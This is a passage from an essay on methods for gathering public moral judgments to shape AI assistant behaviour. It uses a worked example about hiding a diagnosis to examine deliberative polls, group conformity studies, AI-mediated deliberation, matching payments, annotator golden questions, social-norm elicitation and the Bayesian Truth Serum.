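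None of this obliges a company to follow a result it dislikes, which also affects participants' incentives. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* draws on the psychologist Ziva Kunda's finding that people take more care to be accurate if they expect their opinions to count and must explain them to others. Participants have to explain their opinions in a small group, but only the sponsor can give them reason to expect that those opinions will count.

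### Learning or conformity

Participants in these polls did learn facts. In the 2023 forum, the share of German participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose from 39.5% to 60%, and Spanish and American participants improved by about 16 points. But someone can learn a fact from the briefing and then change her moral judgment because of the people in her group. Comparing participants with the control group can't separate these causes, because the control group had neither the briefing nor the social pressure.

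The running example suggests a better test. Suppose 60% of the population approve of helping to hide the diagnosis and the organisers form random groups of ten. About 63% of the groups will start with an approving majority, 20% will be evenly split and 17% will start with a disapproving majority. If everyone then adopts the majority view in their own group, and the evenly split groups stay split, total approval rises from 60% to about 73%:

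63% + (20% ÷ 2) = 73%

Good arguments in the briefing could also raise approval to 73%, so we can't tell the cause from the total. The groups that began with a disapproving majority help to separate the two explanations. These groups should move further towards disapproval if people are conforming, but towards approval, like the other groups, if people are learning from arguments that favour helping.

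In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn made group-level comparisons of this kind across 21 deliberative polls. They looked for three patterns in 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue. *Homogenization* means that opinions within a group become less varied. *Polarization* means that a group's average moves towards the end of the scale it was already nearer. *Domination* means that the average moves towards the views that socially advantaged members held at the start.

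They found none of these to be strong or routine. Opinions became slightly more alike, but groups moved slightly towards the middle of the scale and away from the initial views of advantaged members. This is good evidence that the format does not usually push groups to extremes, but weaker evidence about any one question, because moderation on some issues could have offset polarization on others. Fishkin also has an interest in the method's reputation because he invented it.

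David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie found a very different outcome in a 2005 experiment in Colorado. They recruited people from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, and screened them to make sure they fitted their city's reputation. Groups of about six people from the same city discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, and members of each group agreed more with one another. The same changes appeared in the anonymous answers people gave after the discussion, so a private questionnaire was not enough to prevent them.

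The two findings are compatible because the discussions were so different. The Colorado groups were like-minded by design, received no balanced briefing, heard no competing experts and had to try to reach a group decision. Sunstein explains polarization partly by the arguments people hear. In a group of conservatives, most of the new arguments a member hears will be conservative. People may also adjust their position to remain in good standing with the group.

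Random sampling protects against this only when the population is divided. If 60% of the population approves, the woman who disapproves has a 1% chance of being in a group where all nine other members approve. If 90% approves, the chance is 39%. On a question where most people already agree, many random groups will be as one-sided as the groups in Colorado, and the few dissenters will often be alone.

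The AI polls give mixed evidence of conformity. If participants were mainly conforming, differences between the kinds of people in a discussion group should usually shrink. Chang and colleagues found that chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together. But in Brazil, the gap between men and women on whether chatbots should be human-like grew from 7 to 14 percentage points. In Germany, the 18- to 24-year-olds, who numbered fewer than 30, moved away from older participants on whether chatbots may say offensive things.

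Agreement across social divisions is also hard to interpret. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a 2021 poll on climate and energy, with 962 participants in 104 groups and 661 controls. Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change, and majorities of Republicans came to support "serious action". The researchers call it depolarization when the two parties' average positions move closer together, but a critic could call the same movement homogenization. The averages would look the same whether Republicans learned from hearing the other side's case for the first time or conformed to the answer they sensed that educated people in the discussion respected.

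### Moral dilemmas in groups

Most deliberative polls concern policy, where facts can change an opinion. Several experiments have tested what happens when groups discuss moral questions directly.

Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019), asked live audiences in two countries to judge controversial acts, with 3,288 people in the first study and 582 in the second. Each person rated how acceptable an act was and how confident they felt, then joined a group of three that tried to agree on a rating. Groups that succeeded often had members with extreme views and low confidence, plus one with a moderate view and high confidence. The researchers called these confident moderates "confident grays" and found that they had the most influence on the group's rating.

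A group can reach agreement without anyone giving in to a majority if one member is confident in a middle rating. But the agreed rating may be a compromise that most members would not have chosen alone. If one person rates hiding the diagnosis at 0, another at 10 and the third at 5, a group rating of 5 would conceal the disagreement that the developer wanted to measure.

Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami compared group judgments with private ones in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2022). Participants judged dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit the greatest number. They answered alone, then agreed on an answer in groups of four or five, then answered alone again. The groups approved of breaking the rule more often than their members did alone, before or after the discussion. In a second experiment, conducted online, the researchers also measured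 anxiety, which fell during the discussion. They suggest that sharing a decision makes it less stressful to endorse breaking a rule.

Here participants' private answers after the discussion differed from their group's collective answers, which supports Fishkin's decision not to ask groups for a verdict. A group that had to decide about the diagnosis together might approve the lie more readily than its members would alone.

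Other researchers have studied the pressure to agree without any discussion, by adapting Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s. In those experiments, actors gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and real participants went along with them about a third of the time. In 2013, Payel Kundu and Denise Cummins replaced the lines with moral dilemmas. People who heard actors condemn a normally acceptable act judged it less permissible than people who answered alone, and people who heard actors approve of an act that most people condemn judged it more permissible. The same year, Chiara Lisciandra and colleagues found that participants conformed more on moral questions when they were more aware of other people's presence.

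In Asch's experiments, conformity fell sharply when participants could write their answers privately or had just one ally. A deliberative poll lets everyone answer privately, and anyone whose view is reasonably common has an ally. But people can also conform without an audience. In 2017 Meagan Kelly and colleagues showed people online either statistics about how others had answered a moral question or arguments for those answers. Both changed people's judgments, and reasoned arguments had more effect than emotional ones. A good argument that most of the group supports therefore influences people through both its reasoning and its popularity, and they may not know which one changed their minds.

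### Letting AI draft the common ground

The Habermas Machine replaces face-to-face discussion with a written exchange through an AI. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Science* in 2024 and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that free and equal discussion can produce agreement on rational grounds.

Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to draft and select a revised one.

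The experiments had 5,734 participants in all. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, and the revised statements gave weight to dissenting opinions while still reflecting the majority's. The researchers repeated the experiment with a sample of about 200 people that resembled the UK population.

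Because participants never meet, dissenters have less reason to fear disapproval. But participants who know how the system works have a new reason to misreport their views. The system chooses the statement by combining rankings, so exaggerating an opinion or criticism could pull the result towards their own view, as an insincere ballot can in an election with several options. A statement can also win support by being vague. People who approve of hiding the diagnosis and people who disapprove might all endorse "families should balance honesty with compassion", which doesn't tell the assistant what to do when a son asks for a false explanation.

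Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, tested a process for turning large online dialogues into specific rules. Their system searched for points of agreement and used GPT-4 to turn them into policy clauses. Experts and members of the public refined the clauses before a final vote.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Prabhu (2026) tested AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf. An agent had more influence on the policy when it was instructed to be more verbose or less cooperative, so users could gain by telling their agents to be stubborn. Most of the 746 people in the main study preferred to take part themselves.

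A less drastic option is to use AI before the discussion begins. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups. After a chatbot had helped them reflect on their own views, people made more sophisticated arguments and showed more respect for counterarguments, especially in groups that disagreed. Someone who has worked out why she objects to a lie may also more easily notice if she later gives way for a bad reason, though the experiment did not test that.

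### Asking which value is wiser

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman designed Moral Graph Elicitation in 2024 to separate people's values from impulses, fads and social pressure. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which all three co-wrote, argues that a record of someone's choices mixes these influences with their values. For example, a person who puts career before family makes the same choice whether they are ambitious or worried about what the neighbours think.

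A participant first sees a difficult request to a chatbot and says how the chatbot should respond. A language model then interviews the participant about what they would pay attention to when making a good choice in that situation, and summarises the answer on a "values card". A man who approves of hiding the diagnosis might say that the chatbot should protect his mother's peace of mind, and his card would list what he would look for, such as signs that the truth would frighten her.

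Next, participants read short stories about someone who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and they judge whether that person has become wiser. One story might describe a daughter who used to protect her father from bad news and now tries to find out how much he wants to know. If many participants judge that she has become wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The arrows form a network called a moral graph, and the method favours the values that people most consistently judge wiser than others.

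The designers tested it on 500 Americans with three requests chosen to be divisive, including one for advice about an abortion. About 89% of the participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the resulting graph was fair even if their own value had not ranked highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked highest, although the system was not set up to treat these people as experts.

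The method gives participants no reason to guess what the majority thinks and doesn't require them to defend their answers to a group. But a determined participant can still judge her own value wiser than every alternative. Others may choose what sounds wise, since praising a value they would not live by has no consequences for them. The language model also chooses the words on the cards, and "protecting her peace of mind" will probably attract more support than "keeping her in the dark".

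### Whose view the result is

Participants in a deliberative poll start as a sample of the public, but they then spend a weekend deliberating, which the rest of the public has not done. This can change which policy is most popular. Before the 2023 forum, the most popular answer among American participants, chosen by 34%, was that a chatbot should reveal that it is a bot every time it replies. Afterwards only 19% chose it, and the most popular answer, at 39%, was to inform users once, when they register. A company that follows the second result can say that people chose it after hearing the arguments, but most of its users have not heard them and may still want a reminder with every reply.

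The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if deliberation changes opinions substantially, many people outside the room will disagree with the result and have no obvious reason to accept it as theirs. Fishkin's group replies that the result represents what those people would think under good conditions, and that broadcasting the arguments or extending online deliberation to far more people could narrow the gap between participants and the public. But if the groups were one-sided or the briefing was slanted, the result is a less reliable guide to what people would think under good conditions, and a wider public that deliberated in the same way would repeat the error.

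Even after a well-run poll, the developer must choose between the answers participants gave before deliberation and those they gave after it. Suppose approval of hiding the diagnosis falls from 60% to 45% after participants hear from doctors and from patients who were deceived. The first figure is the better guide to what users currently believe and to how many of them will object if the assistant refuses to help. The second may be better evidence of what is right, provided that the change came from the testimony rather than the influence of other participants. If the developer wants the sample to decide as representatives of the public, it has to say in advance which questionnaire will count.

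## Paying people to match other people's answers

A matching payment is a bonus for giving the same answer as someone else. The developer can compare each respondent with one other person chosen at random, or pay everyone who gives the most common answer. In the running example, either version gives everyone a reason to say that the assistant should help hide the diagnosis, including the people who think it shouldn't.

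### What the bonus rewards

Suppose the developer pays $1 to each respondent whose answer matches that of a randomly chosen person, and that everyone else answers sincerely. The woman who disapproves of hiding the diagnosis expects 66% of other people to approve, so her average earnings are:

- saying "approve": 0.66 × $1 = 66 cents
- saying "disapprove": 0.34 × $1 = 34 cents

She earns 32 cents less on average if she answers honestly. The man who approves expects 78% of people to agree with him, so he earns more by being honest. If everyone chooses the answer that pays more, the developer records 100% approval and can't tell whether 10% or 40% of people actually disapprove.

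Honesty costs the woman more as other dissenters switch to "approve". If half of them switch, she expects 83% of people to give that answer, and honesty costs her 66 cents. If all of them switch, it costs her the full dollar. Someone willing to give up 50 cents to state her real view would therefore answer honestly at first and conform later. If people are instead paid for giving the most common answer, she is almost certain to lose the whole dollar by disagreeing in a large group, even at the start, because she knows that at least 60% of the population approves.

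Matching payments are sometimes compatible with honesty. Suppose everyone initially believed that approval was either 20% or 80%, with equal probability. A person who approves would then put a probability of 80% on the higher figure and expect 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% of others to approve. A person who disapproves would expect 68% to disapprove. Both would expect to earn more by being honest if others were honest, so honesty would be an equilibrium. With two possible answers, this requires people on each side to expect at least half of the others to agree with them. Anyone who knows that her moral view is unpopular doesn't meet this condition.

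### Agreement on any answer

Everyone giving the same answer is an equilibrium, whatever the population thinks, as with the two observers who always write "dry". If everyone else ticks the box at the top of the form, someone who approves earns the most by ticking it too, even if it is labeled "disapprove".

These equilibria also pay better than honesty. When 60% of people approve and everyone answers honestly, two randomly chosen people match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If everyone ticks the top box instead, they always match. Annotators who can talk to one another, say in an online forum, could therefore raise their pay by agreeing on a rule unrelated to the diagnosis.

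Waggoner and Chen studied what paying people to match each other's answers can reveal in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (2014). One of their examples is the ESP Game, which collected labels for more than 100 million images. Two players see the same picture and type words that describe it, and they score when both type the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" instead, because the other player may not know the species.

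Waggoner and Chen prove that games like this have an equilibrium in which players report only what is common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if all the players know it, all of them know that they all know it, and so on without end. In the running example, the starting belief about public opinion is common knowledge, but no individual's moral view is. Based on that belief alone, a random person has a 75% chance of approving, so the common-knowledge answer is "approve" for everybody.

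They also prove that no payment rule can guarantee more than this when nobody can verify the answers, unless the designer makes assumptions about how different people's information is related. Scores that correct for an answer's expected popularity depend on such assumptions. Equilibria in which the answers contain no information are almost impossible to avoid under any rule.

Players who reason about one another may also fail to reach the common-knowledge answer. A player might start with her honest answer, work out what her partner would say, choose the best reply, and then realise that her partner is doing the same. Waggoner and Chen show that this reasoning leads to the common-knowledge answer if players must report an average. If they must say which of two outcomes is more likely, both can end up naming the less likely one even when they know that the other outcome is almost certain.

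### Agreement checks on annotators

An annotator can face the same incentive without a bonus for matching. When OpenAI's researchers compared InstructGPT candidates' labels with their own, agreeing improved a candidate's chance of being hired. A project that accepts a label only if other annotators chose the same one also pays for agreement, because rejected work earns nothing. The answer that benefits an annotator most depends on whose labels the project compares hers with. If the woman who disapproves thinks the designers are strict about deception, she can safely be honest when they check her labels against their own, but she has a reason to lie when they check them against other annotators' labels.

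Employers use these checks because they can't see whether an annotator has read the material. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse a contract in which the employer mixes "golden questions", whose answers it already knows, with ordinary ones. Annotators receive a base payment, plus a bonus if they do well enough on the golden questions.

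Suppose there are 20 golden questions with two options each, and the pass mark is 16. Assume that anyone who reads a question gets it right and anyone who doesn't has a 50% chance.

| Share of questions the annotator reads | Expected accuracy | Chance of earning the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.6% |
| Half | 75% | 41% |
| Four-fifths | 90% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

An annotator who already reads four-fifths of the questions gains only four percentage points by reading the rest, which may not be worth the effort. Liu and colleagues show that this calculation makes the test much less reliable than standard statistics suggest. If effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially as the company added golden questions. When annotators adjust their effort to the pass mark, the variance of the result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n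 is the number of golden questions. Quadrupling n then cuts the variance by slightly more than half.

Golden questions need clear answers and must look like the ordinary questions. If thoughtful people would split 50–50 on a question, the company can't tell a considered answer from a random one. To find clear cases, Liu and colleagues used a reward model to predict how likely people were to prefer one reply to another, and picked the pairs with the most certain predictions. In most of the six data sets they examined, the predictions matched the human label for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. They suggest that human experts could then check the selection.

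They tested the idea with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Some annotators received golden questions, and others received obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. In each group, the researchers compared annotators who passed every test question with those who failed at least one. The gap in accuracy on the ordinary questions was larger with golden questions, so these were better at identifying careful workers. The experiment doesn't show how much a bonus would improve anyone's work.

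Golden questions should distort answers to contested moral questions less than matching payments do. The question about the diagnosis divides people, so it wouldn't qualify as golden, and an annotator's answer to it shouldn't affect her bonus. She can't be sure, because golden questions look like all the others, but she can guess that a company would avoid testing her on a contested question.

An annotator paid to match other people's answers has more reason to hide her view when nearly everyone disagrees with her. A reward model is trained on past annotators' choices, so the "correct" answer to a golden question (one used to test annotators) is usually the one that most earlier annotators would have given. Someone who reaches an unusual moral conclusion after careful thought may fail the test along with people who clicked at random.

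### Measuring social norms

Economists pay people to report the common view when they want to measure social norms, which are a group's shared understandings of which actions are appropriate. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber introduced the most popular method in 2013, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*. They asked 199 people at three American universities to rate possible actions on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end, they picked one action at random and paid $5 or $10 to everyone who had given it the most common rating in their session.

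Krupka and Weber knew that this game has many equilibria. They relied on focal points, which are answers that stand out because people share a culture and expect one another to notice them. If there is a norm against an action, "inappropriate" stands out. They didn't offer a neutral rating because people might have matched their answers by choosing the middle of the scale for convenience. The method therefore works only if the group shares a norm and its members use it to match their answers.

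The main test used the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. In the standard version, the person deciding has $10 and can give some of it away. In the "bully" version, each person starts with $5 and the one deciding can give or take money. The possible final amounts are the same in both versions, but respondents judged taking more harshly than giving. On a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate), their average rating was −0.44 for giving $2 and −0.67 for taking $3, although both leave the other person with $2.

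Krupka and Weber then used the ratings to explain how other people behaved when they played for real money. They assumed that a person values an action a according to:

u(a) = V(money from a) + γ × N(a)

Here V is the value the person places on the money, N is the average rating of the action and γ is how much the person cares about following norms. The estimate across several versions of the game is that people would give up roughly $5 to act appropriately instead of inappropriately.

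If a developer used this method for the diagnosis, the woman who disapproves should say that helping the family is socially appropriate. Her answer would be a prediction of the most common rating, as the task requires, rather than a sign of conformity.

### Asking for the personal view first

In *Do the right thing*, Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao (2009) use two questions to separate personal views from predictions. According to a review of these methods by Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025), *Experimental methods*, participants first said whether someone in a dictator game should split the money about equally, and received no bonus for this answer. They then guessed how many of the others had said yes, and earned a bonus if they were correct. Bicchieri and Xiao also distinguish what people expect others to do from what they believe others think they ought to do.

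In the running example, the woman would first say that she disapproves and then estimate how many people approve. The developer would get a 60–40 split from the first question and a set of forecasts from the second. The forecasts depend on how the bonus works. If it goes only to people who name the exact percentage, she should write 60%, which she thinks has an 80% chance of being right. The man who approves should write 90%, which he thinks has a 60% chance. To get their expected values of 66% and 78% instead, the developer would have to reduce the bonus by an amount that rises with the square of the error.

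People can still answer the question about their personal views dishonestly. If they claim a more respectable view than they hold, the second question can spread the error, because the bonus rewards guessing what others said, not what others believe. Charness and colleagues report that Diego Aycinena and colleagues looked for this effect and found it was small and not statistically significant. It should be a serious problem only when people have reasons to misreport and realise that others have the same reasons.

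Both methods can be hard to interpret when a population has several norms. Suppose half the respondents rate helping the family as very appropriate and half as very inappropriate. They may belong to two communities with different norms, or to one community whose members are unsure what the others think. Folco Panizza and colleagues dealt with this by asking participants to describe every distinct set of norms they thought existed and to estimate how many people in 100 held each. Charness and colleagues report that participants described four or five views on average, even for a simple dictator game.

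In another variation, Robert Schmidt gave people 100 tokens to divide among the four ratings and paid €0.20 for each token on the rating that attracted the most tokens overall. People can express doubt by spreading their tokens, but this doesn't raise their expected earnings. Someone who thinks one rating has a 66% chance of winning expects to earn the most by putting all 100 tokens on it. She would spread them only to reduce the risk of earning nothing.

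### Whether the bonus changes the ratings

Most experiments have found that the bonus makes little difference. *Incentivizing social norm elicitation* (Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo, 2026) describes a 2015 experiment by Veselý in which 270 university students rated offers in an ultimatum game. In this game, one person proposes how to divide money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The students' ratings were the same with and without a bonus for matching.

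Krupka and Weber asked respondents whether they believed an action was appropriate, but paid them for giving the most common answer. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, examined this contradiction by giving 1,228 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk one of six versions of the task. Four versions offered a $0.75 bonus for matching the most common answer, and varied either how often people were reminded of the bonus or whether the question asked for their own view or most people's. The other two offered no bonus, and one asked for people's own view while the other asked for most people's.

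Neither the wording nor the bonus made a systematic difference. But only 52% of people in the first experiment could say afterwards whether they had been asked to give their own view or to predict what most people thought. König-Kersting then repeated the experiment with questions that people had to answer correctly before they could begin. This time 69% remembered the task correctly, but the ratings hardly changed.

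In *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025) found similar confusion among 751 Americans. Nearly half of those who did the Krupka–Weber task, with or without a bonus, misunderstood it at first, compared with fewer than 10% of those who gave their own evaluation. Everyone had to correct their mistakes before continuing. Again, paying people to match did not significantly change their ratings.

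All the methods showed that people disapprove more of taking than giving, but the size of the gap varied. For actions that left the decider with more money than the other person, paid Krupka–Weber respondents rated taking 0.22 points lower than giving, while people who gave their own evaluations rated it 0.43 points lower. Huffman and colleagues think the main reason is that people who are unsure what others will say respond less to the details of a situation.

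The unpaid evaluations were also the best predictors, by a small margin, of how 106 students had behaved in Krupka and Weber's original experiment. Huffman and colleagues compared the methods using the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of fit on which lower scores are better. The unpaid evaluations scored 417.8 and the paid Krupka–Weber ratings 419.6. The students' choices were therefore about 2.5 times as likely under the model based on the unpaid evaluations, which is weak evidence for preferring it. Charness and colleagues describe another comparison, by Aycinena and colleagues, in which the Krupka–Weber method did better than the two-question method.

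Huffman and colleagues asked the unpaid evaluators what was "socially" appropriate, defined as what most people would agree was correct or ethical. The evaluators therefore had to consider other people's opinions even without a bonus for matching them, so these results do not show that purely personal judgments predict behaviour best.

### A bonus that removed a self-serving bias

Fallucchi and colleagues tested the bonus in situations where it seemed more likely to matter. Two of their three studies, with 3,617 of the 5,114 participants, compared paid and unpaid answers. The third tested whether the researcher's sex affected unpaid answers and found no effect.

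In the first study, 1,105 people in the UK rated the behaviour of a doctor who ignored a beggar, a company that raised the price of a drug when demand rose, and a student who took a lost wallet. All participants also predicted the most common rating, but only some could earn £1 for each correct prediction. The bonus was large for a task that took about five minutes, but it didn't significantly improve attention or understanding.

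The researchers also tested whether the bonus would lead people to match on an irrelevant cue. In the story about the beggar, they mentioned that the doctor had read an article calling it "very socially appropriate" to ignore beggars. Respondents offered the bonus were no more likely to follow this hint. The bonus did seem to affect one of the three ratings, the drug company's, which averaged −0.79 without the bonus and −0.87 with it. The researchers had suspected the opposite, that thinking about money would make people more tolerant of the company.

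The second study gave people a personal interest in the answer. Its 2,512 participants copied strings of letters and numbers, then learned whether they had done better or worse than another person. For most of them, the researchers chose at random whether that person would be a stronger or weaker performer. Participants then rated how appropriate it would be to give a £0.50 bonus to whoever had done better. As before, they had to predict the most common rating.

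| Payment for matching | Average rating by people who had done worse | Average rating by people who had done better | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.626 | 0.705 | 0.079 |
| £1 | 0.674 | 0.667 | −0.007 |

People tended to report a norm that suited them when they weren't paid to match other people's answers. This tendency disappeared when they were paid, and the share who understood the task rose from 61% to 72%.

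The bias was small to begin with, about 4% of the length of the scale, and it was inconsistent. The first 484 unpaid participants showed almost no gap, while the next 1,020 showed a gap of 0.112. Fallucchi and colleagues collected the paid answers later, from a separate group, so participants weren't randomly assigned to the paid or unpaid version. Even so, the difference between the paid and unpaid gaps was statistically significant. The result also makes sense, because the £1 bonus gave people a reason to predict accurately even when they had something to gain from a biased prediction.

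This explains how payment can remove a bias in this experiment but have no effect in most others. People reading about a stranger who divides $10 gain nothing by misdescribing the norm, so a bonus has no bias to correct, whereas people who might lose £0.50 have a reason to misdescribe it. Similarly, a man who wants help hiding his mother's diagnosis might tell the developer that most people approve of doing so, to make his request seem more reasonable. A bonus for accuracy would encourage him to report what he really expects, but it wouldn't reveal what he thinks is right.

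The choice of subject also helps explain why confusion did so little harm. König-Kersting points out that personal views and social norms are close together in the dictator game. Suppose 97% of people personally approve of an equal split. If half the respondents give their own view and the other half correctly predict that most people approve, 98.5% of the answers will be "approve", so it hardly matters which question people think they are answering.

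The same confusion would matter much more on a divided question. Suppose 60% of respondents personally approve of hiding the diagnosis. If half of the respondents gave their own view and the other half correctly predicted the majority's, 80% would say "approve" (30% from the first half and 50% from the second). If everyone correctly predicted the majority's view, 100% would. A developer can't assume that the method would be as robust on contested questions as it has been in dictator games.

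### When most people misjudge what most people think

People's predictions of each other's answers are a poor guide to their personal judgments if they are wrong about what others think. Psychologists call this kind of error *pluralistic ignorance*. It can persist because people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, so they don't find out how many others agree with them.

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that the vast majority of young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but substantially underestimated how many other men did. Under the country's guardianship system, husbands typically had the final say on whether their wives could work. An earlier version by Bursztyn and colleagues adds that the men misjudged even their own neighbours. According to J-PAL's *The Effects of Misperceptions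 of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*, the sample consisted of 500 married men, and fewer than 15% of Saudi women over 15 were in the labour market in 2017.

The researchers told a randomly chosen group of the men how many men actually supported women working outside the home. These men became more willing to help their wives look for work, even when they had to give something up to do so. Months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home. The men's earlier reluctance had therefore come partly from misjudging other people's views. A survey of the norm could have recorded this mistaken belief accurately without revealing the actual level of support.

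Such a mistake changes a man's answer to a matching question only if it is large enough that he gets the majority view wrong. Suppose 80% of men support women working. A supporter who thinks the figure is 65% still expects to earn more by saying that he supports women working, but one who thinks it is 40% expects to earn more by saying that he opposes it. If all the men believed the figure was 40%, a matching payment could produce unanimous opposition even though most of them are in favour.

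The running example can go wrong in the same way, because respondents choose their answers according to what they believe about the population, and that belief may be mistaken. Suppose only 40% of people approve of hiding the diagnosis, but everyone still thinks that approval is either 60% or 90%. Everyone seeking the bonus would still say "approve", and the developer would record 100% approval for something that most people think is wrong. Publishing that figure would make the mistake harder to correct, because it would seem to confirm what everyone already believed.

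The developer could detect the problem by asking people for their own views before their predictions. It would find that 40% approve but everyone predicts at least 60%. This works only if people answer the personal question honestly, and someone who believes her neighbours would condemn her may not trust the developer to keep her answer private.

The developer also can't assume that people who misjudge opinion on one question will misjudge it in the same way on a related one. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a later survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, who too underestimated support for women working. But the pattern was markedly different for questions about the effects on the family.

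## The Bayesian Truth Serum and other peer-prediction scores

A developer can pay people based on how their answers compare with other people's, without favouring the popular answer, if the payment accounts for how popular people expected each answer to be. Economists call this peer prediction. It relies on a person's own view being evidence about other people's views. The woman who disapproves of hiding the diagnosis expects 66% approval, while the man who approves expects 78%, so an honest answer from either of them helps predict the next person's answer.

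### Treating an answer as a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) designed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* mainly for reviews. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a bonus for agreeing with the next buyer would lead her to hide her bad experience. In their method, she reports only her own experience. The organiser works out what someone with that experience should expect the next buyer to report, and scores her on how well this forecast matches the next buyer's actual report.

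The organiser does this with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives forecasters their highest average score for stating the probabilities they believe. The simplest one is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. In the running example, the developer would treat "disapprove" as a forecast of 66% approval and "approve" as a forecast of 78%. The woman expects 66%, so her average scores are:

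- saying "disapprove": 0.66 × ln 0.66 + 0.34 × ln 0.34 = −0.64
- saying "approve": 0.66 × ln 0.78 + 0.34 × ln 0.22 = −0.68

She does better by answering honestly because the developer then scores her on the forecast she believes. The man who approves also does better by being honest, with a score of −0.53 rather than −0.56. The scores are negative, but the developer can add a fixed amount to every payment without changing which answer pays more.

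The developer can also pay more per point, so that the reward for honesty outweighs other motives. Suppose falsely saying "approve" would spare the woman embarrassment that she would pay $1 to avoid. Honesty earns her about 0.038 points more, so the developer would have to pay her more than $26 per point.

The method's main drawback is that the developer must know the common prior, which here means the two possible approval figures and their probabilities. A website can estimate the prior from thousands of old reviews, but a developer asking a new moral question has no such record.

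### Prelec's score

In 2004 the economist Dražen Prelec removed this requirement with the Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS). Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Respondents must still share a prior, but the developer doesn't need to know it. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, restate the score as the sum of two parts:

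information score = ln (actual share who gave your answer / geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share)

prediction score = α × Σ (over all answers k) actual share of k × ln (your predicted share of k / actual share of k)

The geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product. The information score is positive when an answer is more common than respondents collectively predicted. The prediction score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, and respondents get the highest average score by forecasting what they really expect. The developer chooses the weight α, and if α = 1, everyone's scores add up to zero.

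The woman expects her answer to be surprisingly common even though she expects to be in the minority. She thinks 34% of people will disapprove. Others who disapprove will predict the same, but those who approve will predict only 22%, because they don't have a disapproval of their own as evidence. The collective prediction will therefore be lower than her estimate. The man expects 78% approval and knows that those who disapprove will predict 66%, so he also expects people to underestimate his side.

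### The score in the running example

Suppose everyone answers and forecasts honestly, and 60% approve. Then 60% of respondents predict 78% approval and 40% predict 66%. The geometric mean of these predictions is 0.78^0.6 × 0.66^0.4, or about 73%. For disapproval it is 0.22^0.6 × 0.34^0.4, or about 26%. The two means don't add up to 100%, which is normal for geometric means.

| True approval | Answer | Actual share | Collective prediction | Information score |
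|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Approve | 60% | 73% | −0.20 |
| 60% | Disapprove | 40% | 26% | +0.42 |
| 90% | Approve | 90% | 77% | +0.16 |
| 90% | Disapprove | 10% | 23% | −0.83 |

Nobody knows which figure is true when they answer. The woman gives the 60% figure a probability of 80%, so her expected score for honesty is 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × (−0.83) = +0.17. If she says "approve" instead, she expects −0.12. The man gives the 60% figure a probability of 40%, so he expects +0.02 from honesty and −0.33 from saying "disapprove". Both therefore expect a higher score from honesty, whereas under a matching payment the woman would have lost money by being honest.

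She also has no reason to misreport her forecast. If she said "disapprove" but gave the man's forecast of 78% approval, her prediction score would fall by about 0.04 on average.

The scores also rank respondents. *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) shows that when everyone is honest, a person's total score depends on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true state of the world. Suppose that state is the level of public approval, which is in fact 60%. The woman gave that figure a probability of 80% and the man gave it 40%, so with α = 1 her total exceeds his by ln(0.8/0.4), or 0.69. Her higher score means she judged public opinion better than he did, but it doesn't show which of them is right about the lie.

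### Whether a moral view works like a signal

The proof treats each person's view as a *signal*, an observation whose probability depends on the state of the world, like a diner's experience of a restaurant. It also assumes that people who give the same answer have the same evidence about everyone else. Either assumption can fail for moral views.

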